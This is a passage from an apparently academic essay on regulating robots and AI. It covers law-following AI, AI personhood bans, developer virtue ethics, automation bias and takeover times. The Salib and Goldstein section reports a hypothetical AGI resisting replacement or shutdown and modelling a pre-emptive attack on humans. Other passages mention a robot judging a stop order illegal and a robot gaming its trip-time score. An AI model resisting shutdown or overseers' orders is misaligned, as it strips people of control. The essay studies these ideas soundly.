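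The knife example is persuasive about what people should want from a clever knife, but a court can't usefully fine a knife, so it would have to enforce the requirement against whoever makes or carries one. O'Keefe and colleagues propose much the same for AI agents. Their sample rules include a duty on developers to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, and strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that doesn't. In high-stakes settings, above all government, an agent would have to pass an evaluation before anyone could deploy it. They call agents "human-designed artifacts", and argue that people should be able to build them to refuse to break the law for this reason. Law-following AI therefore treats a machine as both an artefact and a legal actor, because it drops the assumption that only people and their organisations have legal duties but still relies on rules for people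 to enforce the machine's duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave robots out of their proposal because they regard robotics as a separate field in which progress has been slower. The proposal would be easier to apply to the orders the hospital robot receives than to its movements. If a porter told the robot to take morphine to the car park, it could check whether he was authorised and refuse if he was not. The late braking is harder to prevent this way because nobody gave the robot an unlawful order. To comply with a duty of reasonable care, it would have to recognise that a man on crutches was hurrying because of it. Its makers would probably still have to translate the duty into limits on speed and braking, which they are already expected to do under machinery law.

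### Can a machine follow the law well enough?

Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes directly. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the idea. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that one OpenAI model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, whereas a model from 2022 had earned no better than a B.

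However, a system that knows the law may not obey it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a system trained by deep learning isn't ordinary code and that its behaviour can't be reduced to fixed rules. Sandberg saw the same difficulty in 2016. He thought designers could build robots whose plans provably obey certain principles, but only by giving up methods such as deep neural networks, which would make the robots somewhat less capable. The evaluation that O'Keefe and colleagues propose partly addresses the problem. It can show that an agent refused unlawful orders in a thousand trials, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the agent will refuse the next one.

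An agent that obeyed every law might also be unwelcome. Participants at the Cambridge workshop observed that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. Someone would also have to decide whether the machine should interpret a statute by its wording or its purpose. A robot that followed the exact wording of a rule against blocking corridors might keep moving instead of waiting while nurses dealt with an emergency.

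The workshop also discussed how careful a machine should be. The reasonable-person standard may be too low for a machine that can react faster than any human. One proposal would treat an AI's behaviour as unreasonable if the AI causes injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. This would suit the hospital robot quite well, since an inspector could compare its injury rate with that of porters and other robots without finding out what it "intended".

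Even a perfectly obedient machine could do harm that existing law doesn't cover. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people perform them but harmful at a machine's speed or scale. One porter calling a lift at visiting time causes little inconvenience, but thirty robots calling lifts at once could keep patients from reaching surgery. Legislators would have to write new rules for such cases, and could address those rules either to the robots or to the hospital that schedules the robots.

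Law-following AI would mainly strengthen people's power to set terms, because limits enacted by a legislature would operate inside the machine. By design, users would lose some operating control, since they could no longer make the machine do anything unlawful. Supervision could also suffer if a robot assessed an order to stop as illegal, for instance because stopping would block a fire exit. A law-following robot would therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rule on stopping even when it assessed stopping as illegal.

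### Limited rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that duties alone would restrain future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They expect laws that hold humans accountable to fail once such systems can operate without human oversight. This clearly supports premise 3, but only for AGI, and the hospital robot is not AGI.

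Under present law, an AGI would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by only 40%, the company would have good reason to replace it with a system whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AGI would have reason to resist, since it couldn't achieve its goals after being switched off. Each side would then have reason to disable the other first.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The following numbers only illustrate the structure. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to humans, and the second is its value to the AGI.

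| What happens | Under present law | If both can also trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3, 3 | 8, 8 |
| Only humans attack | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only the AGI attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In this illustration, humans under present law get a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by attacking a peaceful AGI, and 1 instead of 0 by attacking a hostile one. The AGI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1. Trade raises the payoff from mutual peace to 8, so each side does better by choosing peace if it trusts the other to do the same. But attacking is still the better response to an attack, so trade doesn't guarantee peace.

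Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm under tort law. Companies already have these rights. People might, for example, promise an AGI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. Many small bargains would instead give each side a reason to keep the other around.

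They consider two alternatives and reject both. Punishing an AGI for breaking the law would do little to deter it if it already expected its owner to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would be hard to rely on, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AGIs became more capable. Such a right would also benefit one side only at the other's expense, whereas both sides gain from a trade.

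One worry is that people would soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if an AGI were better than people at everything, its time might be so valuable that it would gain by paying people to do some of the work. They accept that rights would not solve every problem and that catastrophic conflict could still arise. AI Frontiers adds that an AGI could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and power at people's expense, although a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal rights.

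Salib and Goldstein call these rights a prerequisite for imposing duties on AGIs, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties without rights. The disagreement depends largely on whether engineers can reliably build obedience to the law into a machine. If they can, the machine doesn't need rights that it could lose by disobeying. Otherwise it needs a reason to obey, and a threat gives little reason to a system that expects to be treated badly whatever it does.

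The proposal would reduce human control in exchange for safety. A company could no longer keep everything its system earned or forbid it to deal with outsiders. This may be worthwhile for an AGI that people couldn't control anyway, but it would be pointless for the hospital robot, because owning property wouldn't change how the robot brakes and it has no plans that require money.

### State laws that bar AI personhood

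Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI before anyone seriously tried to grant it. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, and it also covers animals, inanimate objects and the environment. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned fellow legislators of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. In 2024, Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and many other things.

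Tennessee followed in 2026 with a law about AI alone. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the state's Senate passed the bill by 26 to 6 and its House by 93 to 2. The law excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person", although AI Frontiers also counts the state among those with a ban.

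Legislators have introduced similar bills in a dozen states since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Some bills address more than personhood. For example, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from being anyone's spouse. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any "machine" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, so it would apply to many robots.

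Supporters of a ban have a practical argument as well as religious and moral ones. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports concern among lawmakers and legal experts that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility. Bryson shares this concern, and the example of the €50,000 fund shows why it is reasonable. Critics think a complete ban is too blunt. AI Frontiers would prefer narrower laws, for example against AI voting, and The Regulatory Review complains that the bans close the question permanently, although a legislature can repeal its own statute. The main immediate effect is that judges can no longer recognise an AI system as a person on their own initiative.

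Whether these laws would also block law-following AI depends on what "person" means. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a legal person has both rights and duties, so an agent with only duties isn't one. But under the theory Liebman describes as dominant, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. An Idaho judge who accepted that theory might find that the state's ban also ruled out duties for machines. A Wisconsin bill would have removed the doubt by barring AI systems from holding any rights or responsibilities. None of this would stop a state from requiring manufacturers to build machines that refuse unlawful orders.

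The bans don't give people any new way to operate, supervise or limit a robot. At most, they preserve existing control by stopping owners from passing their responsibility to a machine.

Bans on legal personality for AI may not fully deny machines its benefits, because companies remain legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who uses AI agents instead of human staff and lets them work without oversight. AI Frontiers notes that the existing bans don't settle whether non-persons can run a corporation. If they can, software could manage a company that owns delivery robots, signs contracts with hospitals and goes bankrupt when patients sue. The company would give its robots much of what electronic personality was meant to provide, including protection from liability. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin address part of this problem by barring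 AI systems from corporate office.

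## The case for relying on the moral awareness of developers

Whatever legal category a legislature chooses for robots, engineers still have to build them. Some roboticists conclude that good robots depend more on good roboticists than on rules. Step 5 of the sceptical argument goes further and relies on developers' consciences alone.

The late-braking hospital robot shows the appeal of this idea. The trouble started when somebody decided to score each trip by how long it took. That choice broke no rule and probably looked purely technical. A developer with moral awareness might have noticed that the score would also affect how the robot treated people on crutches, and added a penalty for making anyone hurry, which would have taken little work at that stage.

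### Roboethics

The movement for ethical roboticists got its name, roboethics, at a symposium in Sanremo in early 2004, which the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto organised with others. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) describe its subject as the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not an artificial ethics for the machines. In a joint interview, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, they add that roboethics is not an "ethical chip" that engineers could install in the hardware.

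In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network funded a project that produced the Roboethics Roadmap. More than fifty scientists and scholars contributed. They did not present it as a declaration of principles because they didn't think they had the authority to issue one. They looked about ten years ahead and put off questions about robot consciousness and rights. Veruggio thinks people should secure human rights for everyone before discussing rights for robots.

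The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, whom Veruggio and Operto cite, found three attitudes among roboticists. Some thought their work was strictly technical and carried no social or moral responsibility. Others asked whether a particular robot would do good or harm by the standards of their society. A third group worried about long-term effects, such as a widening gap between rich and poor countries. The first group is the hardest for the movement to reach and would be the least likely to see anything moral in a scoring rule.

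Veruggio wants to involve roboticists mainly because he doesn't think technology follows a course of its own. In the interview, he argues that economic, political and social forces steer robotics, so engineers who stay out of ethical questions leave the answers to the strongest party, which he takes to be multinational corporations. He wants people to build the ethics of robotics "in parallel with the construction of robotics itself".

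### Ethical roboticists and rewritten laws

*The Ethics of Robotics*, by Kush Agrawal of Delhi Public School, gives a simpler reason for focusing on developers. Agrawal thinks that making an ethical robot would be as hard as making a sentient one, which is a long way off, so for now any ethics has to come from the roboticist. He would discourage work on several types of robot, including those that may deviate from their predefined objectives. That criterion would not rule out the late-braking robot, which pursued its objective too well, so an ethical roboticist would have had to question the objective itself.

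The engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods made a more practical proposal in 2009, when they rewrote Asimov's three laws. Woods complains in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that the popular view of robots "has always been anti-people, pro-robot". In substance, the new laws are:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
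2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and still comply with the other two laws.

The word "highest" in the first law sets a standard above the legal minimum. Murphy and Woods want every project to have a safety plan, checklists for emergencies and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. They suggest that developers imagine what a panel of expert engineers would write about their professionalism after an accident. They also reject unpredictability as an excuse, because designers can be certain that disturbances will occur, even if they can't foresee a particular one.

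Their second law also bears on how a robot should behave in the hospital corridor. They ask whether it is enough for a robot to avoid hitting people there, or whether it should acknowledge them in some way, for instance by saying "excuse me". A developer who took the question seriously would think about how patients experience the robot, which the makers of the late-braking robot failed to do.

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that the rewritten laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. This is a fair objection to the wording of the second and third laws, which begin with "a robot must", but not to the first, which is about what humans may do. Murphy and Woods also explain the second and third laws as requirements for designers. A robot that politely refuses unauthorized orders needs a list of who may give which orders, and people can write that list.

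### What judgement can do that rules can't

Developers make many of the important choices about a robot, such as its goals, its sensors and what it may learn, before any inspector sees it. Often no inspector ever does, because the Machinery Regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines. The manufacturer has to list the foreseeable hazards, but if nobody in the company notices that a hospital robot might frighten people into hurrying, that hazard won't be on the list. The law therefore already relies on developers' moral awareness, which is probably the best argument for cultivating it.

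Rules also lag behind machines, as the late standards for the EU's AI Act show, and even a rule that arrives in time can't cover everything. Operto gives the example of robots that express emotions. Their designers often model faces and gestures on stereotypes of gender, race and class, and she thinks they should consider avoiding this. A safety inspector would have no reason to object to these stereotypes. When the facts are still uncertain, Veruggio and Operto recommend the precautionary principle, under which professionals take precautions against a threat to health or the environment even if science has not fully established the cause. But somebody has to recognise the threat before the principle can be applied.

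A third reason is that rules may weaken the judgement developers need in situations the rules don't cover. In *AI virtues*, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2020) makes this argument about company ethics programmes. He warns that if a company rewards and punishes specific behaviour, its staff may attend to that behaviour and neglect the rest. A fine can make matters worse, because people may treat it as a price and pay it whenever the misconduct is worth more. People also resent restrictions on how they do their work, and may try to get round even justified ones.

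Suppose the hospital robot's maker paid its engineers a bonus for meeting every item on a safety checklist. They would check the speed limit and the safety distance, both of which the late-braking robot respects, and might stop asking whether patients are safe around it. Completing the checklist would give them a reason to think they had finished, though the checklist itself would not have caused the fall.

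### Hagendorff's four basic virtues

Hagendorff's alternative comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about what makes a good person rather than which actions are right. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" describes a result people want, while a virtue is a lasting trait that leads someone to want that result even when no one is checking. Hagendorff is concerned with everyone who develops AI, including managers, not only roboticists.

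To find the virtues, he collected the principles that recurred in reviews of existing AI ethics guidelines. For each principle, he asked which trait would make a developer likely to produce technology that satisfied it. He arrived at four traits, which the last column below applies to the hospital robot.

| Basic virtue | Some of the principles it covers | What a developer with this virtue might do |
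|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness, non-discrimination, inclusion | Test the person detector on people in wheelchairs as well as people on foot |
| Honesty | Openness, explainability, admitting mistakes | Tell the hospital that the robot has trouble with glass doors |
| Responsibility | Accountability, accuracy, long-term consequences | Follow up near misses after the sale |
| Care | Safety, privacy, well-being, sustainability | Find out how frail patients react when the robot approaches |

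Because Hagendorff derived the virtues from guidelines, they omit whatever the guidelines left out. They are also uneven in scope. Care covers nineteen principles, from privacy to peace, so it gives a developer little help when two of them conflict. A caring engineer could want cameras in the corridor to keep patients safe and also want to remove them to protect patients' privacy. But Hagendorff aims to motivate developers to look for a decision procedure, not to provide one, and he leaves the technical methods to them.

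### Prudence and fortitude

People with all four virtues still behave badly at times. Hagendorff explains this using "bounded ethicality," a term from moral psychology for the pressures in people's minds and surroundings that keep them from acting on their values. He adds two second-order virtues, prudence and fortitude, to protect the basic four from these pressures.

Prudence here means knowing one's own weaknesses. Hagendorff describes several that it should help with:

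- People tend to respond to moral problems quickly and intuitively, and often lack the energy to think them through. (He concedes that some cognitive scientists have challenged the theory of fast and slow thinking behind this point.)
- They hold unconscious prejudices and care more about members of their own group. A team of healthy young engineers might take a fall on a geriatric ward less seriously than a fall in their own office.
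- They overrate themselves. If people score their own ethics from 0 to 100 relative to others, most choose a number above 50.
- They fail to do what they say or expect they will do. An engineer may sincerely value safety and still accept rushed testing.
- They switch off their moral concerns, for instance by choosing a harmless name for what they are doing. The team might call late braking "assertive navigation".

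Fortitude is the courage to keep to one's ideals under pressure from colleagues, superiors or the situation. Hagendorff lists deadlines, tiredness and money among these pressures, which can make a moral decision look like a business decision. In one of his examples, a manager wants to launch a risky product as fast as possible, but an employee insists on a pilot first. Such an employee at the robot maker might have insisted on a month of trials with patients who use crutches, which might have revealed the late braking.

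One difficulty with prudence is that people can't easily see their own blind spots. The engineer who most needs it is likely to be the one who already feels sure of being fair. Hagendorff knows this, which may be why he doesn't leave developers to cultivate virtue through private reflection.

### How companies might cultivate the virtues

Hagendorff thinks that people can acquire virtues at any age, through powerful experiences or the atmosphere at work. He recommends that developers learn about the virtues and practical ways to deal with problems such as unfair or fragile software. They should come to believe that their own choices make a difference, because people who think they have no influence don't feel responsible. They should commit themselves publicly, which makes it harder to back out later, and discuss real and invented cases with colleagues. Companies should give them time for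 this.

His other measures change the organisation. Managers should set an example, because staff copy them. Companies should cut stress and time pressure, listen to outside critics and build a culture in which people look after one another. He also wants companies to hire more women, citing business ethics research in which women were less tolerant of unethical conduct than men. Staff may rebel against an ethics programme forced on them, so he suggests fitting it to their existing routines. He also suggests announcing it well before it starts, because people support a policy more readily if its burdens come later.

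Several of these measures would work without making anybody more virtuous. An engineer with an extra month before the launch can test the robot with people who use crutches whether or not she has become braver, and hiring different people changes the team without changing anyone's character. This makes the framework more plausible, because it doesn't depend entirely on moral education. It also makes the framework closer to regulation than it first appears, because a standard or a statute can require companies to allow time for trials.

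### Complement or substitute?

Developers' moral judgement could complement regulation by covering what the law misses, or it could replace regulation. Only replacement would support step 5 of the sceptical argument, and it is hard to find anyone in this literature who defends replacing the law.

Veruggio, who named the movement, wants international safety standards and "a whole new set of laws" covering, for example, how robots may move about in workplaces and public spaces and who is liable for them. Agrawal writes that regulations are needed to protect the community from misuse and negligence, and suggests a legal limit on the proportion of robots in a company's workforce. Murphy and Woods put legal standards into their first law. They criticise research groups that would rather ask for forgiveness than permission, and cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to drive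 a car autonomously across America without all the necessary permits and was stopped by the authorities in Kansas.

Hagendorff comes closest to proposing a substitute, but he wanted to replace guidelines and did not propose repealing any statute. In 2020 he told AI ethicists to "stop repeating bullet points" from ethics codes and concentrate on character. He complained that nothing happens to people who ignore the codes, and he reported the accusation that large technology companies use ethics initiatives to avoid legislation. By 2022 he was presenting the virtues as a complement to principles too, and he accepted that ethics cannot steer or enforce the way binding law does.

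*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a 2023 seminar of roboticists, philosophers and social scientists in Germany. It also combines moral awareness with regulation, calling for universities to teach future engineers to feel responsible for what they design and giving governments a "pivotal role" in making and enforcing rules.

The best case for relying on developers' moral awareness instead of rules would have to build on Hagendorff's warning about compliance. If rules dull developers' judgement more than they improve their conduct, fewer rules would make robots safer. However, people can treat a fine as a price only if they can afford to pay it and carry on, and a manufacturer can't carry on selling a robot that the authorities have ordered it to withdraw. The argument also assumes that developers respond to incentives,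 which is a reason to design the incentives well, but it doesn't show that developers would behave better without any. At most, it gives legislators a reason to avoid rules that people can satisfy by ticking boxes.

### Who needs restraining?

Clive Loughlin, writing as editor of a robotics journal, doubts that ethical codes reach the right people. In *Robot ethics and bad workmen* (Loughlin, 2011), he recalls a visa form that asked whether he had ever committed an act of terrorism. Few terrorists are likely to have answered yes, and he thinks ethical codes have a similar weakness. The roboticists who comply with a code are not the ones to worry about, and the others will ignore it.

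This is a strong objection to relying on conscience alone. A company that knowingly sells a dangerous robot has already noticed the danger, so a training course is unlikely to stop it. The law can at least take the robot off the market. But the objection rests on the assumption that the main danger comes from bad people, and nobody at the hospital robot's manufacturer wanted a patient to break his hip.

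Loughlin finds it reasonable to say that robots should not give the impression of having feelings, but points out that roboticists have already broken this rule "with the very best of intentions". Paro, a furry robot seal for patients in hospitals and care homes, succeeds by imitating an animal, and its makers report that it reduces stress. Decent people disagree about whether this pretence is acceptable, and moral awareness would help them to notice the question.

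### Competition

A company that acts on its conscience can also lose sales to one that doesn't. Suppose one company adds sensors that detect when people are hurrying out of its robot's way, and a rival sells a similar robot without them for €3,000 less. A hospital with a tight budget may well buy the cheaper one. If this happens often enough, the first company has to drop the sensors or leave the market. Murphy and Woods noticed something similar in 2009. Many expensive robots had no software to block dangerous moves while a person was driving, although the technique had been known since the 1960s. They thought the main reason might be that the extra sensors cost money and customers were too confident that nothing would go wrong.

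Hagendorff's answer to such pressure is fortitude, but that is hard for an employee with a mortgage, and it can't make a hospital pay more. A legal requirement for every manufacturer to fit the sensors can help, because the scrupulous one then no longer loses business. Veruggio also distrusts the market, and quotes the French roboticist Philippe Coiffet, who thinks market-driven development won't produce humane robotics unless people take the initiative. Engineers can take some of that initiative, but they need rules to stop competitors from profiting from their restraint.

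### Who gave engineers the authority?

Developers are not answerable to the public the way legislators are. Suppose the hospital robot could drive more assertively and deliver insulin faster, or drive more gently and keep the corridor calmer. An honest and caring engineer could prefer either. Patients, nurses and the hospital's management might all see it differently, but they can't vote the engineer out.

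Hagendorff partly deals with this by recommending outside audits and public participation, which would give affected people a direct voice and could help if developers' virtues fail. Araiza-Illan and colleagues admit that their perspective comes mostly from rich Western countries and may be skewed. Veruggio explicitly denies that conscience is enough for the gravest decisions. He argues that no nation or community alone can give robots a licence to kill, and that the question needs an international debate. Roboticists are one such community, so by his reasoning they can't settle it among themselves.

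### Large teams

One person seldom builds a robot alone. At the manufacturer, one engineer may have written the scoring rule, another the person detector, and a third chosen the brakes. The hospital then assigned the robot to a corridor that none of them had seen. Each could have been careful about their own part and still missed how the parts would combine. People in large groups also tend to feel less responsible, and Veruggio worries that sharing a task with a robot could have the same effect.

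Hagendorff offers the virtue of responsibility as a remedy for this, since it leads people to feel liable for their work even when many others share it. But the person who wrote the scoring rule can feel liable without knowing what happened in the corridor. Araiza-Illan and colleagues add a remedy that doesn't depend on feelings. They divide a robot's life into five phases, from design to maintenance, and want every decision and change, including third-party software updates, to be traceable to someone. They also recommend that an independent organisation check the prototype.

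Wang (2025), in *From Engineering Ethics to Ethical Engineering*, goes further and criticises the whole focus on individual engineers. He argues that their judgement varies, that few mechanisms enforce it, and that teaching them one by one can't keep up with fast, global development. Wang would build ethics into tools and procedures, much as manufacturers build quality checks into production instead of relying only on workers to be careful. One of his examples is an IBM toolkit with dozens of fairness measures, which test whether software treats groups of people differently.

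That number also shows a limit of procedures, because somebody has to decide which measure suits the case. The same would be true of a tool that scored how a robot treats patients. A procedure can make sure that a team asks about frail people, but the team must still recognise a bad answer. Under Wang's proposal, a company therefore needs less moral awareness, but it still needs some.

### Conscience and the artefact view

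People who rely on developers' consciences place all the responsibility with the makers and users of robots, in line with the instrumental theory of technology, and so treat robots as artefacts just as the law does. Veruggio calls machines artefacts designed as tools, and proposes writing "intelligence*" for the robot's version so that no one confuses it with the human kind. Murphy and Woods point out that a robot is legally a product and can't be the responsible party. Agrawal would make an exception for a robot with free will, which he would hold at least partly accountable for its crimes, but he doesn't think such robots exist.

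The sceptical objection to rules is that they treat robots as mere tools, but the proposed remedy, relying on developers' moral awareness, rests on the same assumption. Premise 2, that advanced robots act in ways their makers neither direct nor foresee, is a problem for the remedy too, because if nobody can foresee what a robot will learn, a virtuous engineer can't either.

A virtuous engineer can still decide how much an unpredictable robot may do. Veruggio accepts that learning robots may behave in ways their designers can't predict, and concludes that people may have to limit the robots' autonomy wherever they could cause harm. The maker of the hospital robot could follow this advice by fixing how the robot drives before selling it and letting it learn only which corridors are busy. The Machinery Regulation's limits on self-evolving behaviour work in a similar way.

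## Whether human oversight required by law gives real control

The limits that engineers build into a robot can fail, so the EU's Machinery Regulation and Article 14 of its AI Act also aim to let a person monitor the robot and stop it. That person controls the robot only if they notice that something is wrong and act in time. Researchers have studied how well people do this for decades, though much more with drivers, pilots and radiologists than with people who supervise robots in corridors.

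### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and scholars who discussed autonomous weapons in the 2010s widely agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over them, but had no detailed account of what this meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one that would also cover civilian machines. They argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack control, because the person may be able to influence only an unimportant part of the process, may have too little information, or may not understand what the machine can do.

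Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has two conditions, both adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The first, tracking, requires a system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. It must do so even in situations that haven't come up yet. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

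The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition isn't met if this understanding is split between people. For example, the programmers of a weapon might know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

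Neither condition requires anyone to steer or watch the machine while it acts. The machine may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator. Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander can have full control of a weapon and use it to commit a crime.

The hospital robot that learned to brake late fails the tracking condition much as the wolf classifier does. The hospital wanted quick deliveries that didn't disturb patients, but the robot responded to trip times and to whether people moved aside. That worked well enough until someone on crutches had to get out of its way. The technician could correct the late braking only if they noticed it, and nothing on the screen looked wrong.

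Tracing fails too. The engineer who wrote the scoring rule knows how the robot learns but has never seen the corridor, and the technician, who knows the corridor and feels responsible for what happens there, doesn't know what the robot has learned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check beforehand, as a pilot should before a flight, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. For the technician, this might mean asking the manufacturer how the robot behaves near slow walkers and getting an answer based on tests.

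People can also gain control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. A hospital could send a robot through a service corridor, where it wouldn't rush frail patients.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Those aids were plainly tools, so the problem doesn't depend on whether advanced robots are more than tools.

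One of the clearest experiments comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

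| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers had invented the AI system and its errors, so these percentages don't predict how often radiologists will make mistakes with a real product.

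Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8% when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6% among students. Accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right, so a hospital might reasonably use such a system despite the bias.

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to avoid it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude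 to AI. Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias therefore deals with only part of the problem. If technicians have to fill in a form every time they stop a robot, they will probably stop it less often than they should.

The evidence for automation bias is mixed, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The nurses' study contrasts its results with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied rather little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was correct.

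People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with West Point cadets. Participants made an identification, received AI advice, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and whatever made the cadets less likely to accept incorrect advice didn't seem to make them more likely to accept correct advice.

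A robot's supervisor can make both mistakes. A technician may trust a screen that wrongly shows a clear path, or dismiss a correct alarm because laundry bags set off the last twenty. Deference is probably more dangerous for the technician than for the radiologist, because a wrong suggestion about a mammogram has no effect until the radiologist accepts it, whereas the robot carries on unless the technician intervenes.

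### Taking over from an automated car

A supervisor who notices the problem still needs time to act. The best data on this come from cars that drive themselves under some conditions and signal the driver to take over under others. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such handovers. They define takeover time as the time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

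The average takeover time across studies is 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of this variation comes from the setting, since 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds. Takeover times are also skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest, so a system designed for the average driver gives the slow ones too little time.

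In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. On average, this leaves about six seconds to spare after the driver's first response. Much more time doesn't necessarily help, because drivers may assume a very early request is a false alarm and ignore it.

Good design and practice evidently make a large difference to how quickly people take over from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people take over sooner if the situation is urgent, if they aren't holding a device or looking at something else, and if they have already practised a takeover in the experiment. A request they can hear or feel works better than one they can only see. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51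 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time.

A driver can take over quickly from an automated car and still do it badly. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the larger meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and that averages hide collisions because they are outliers. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), several studies found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings did not reliably take over better, and that mental load mattered more. A rule that requires an overseer to be well informed may therefore achieve little if the overseer is also overloaded.

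Most of these experiments used driving simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) instead draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that controlled their own speed and steering while the driver supervised. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and kept 6,206 for analysis.

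In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, meaning how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

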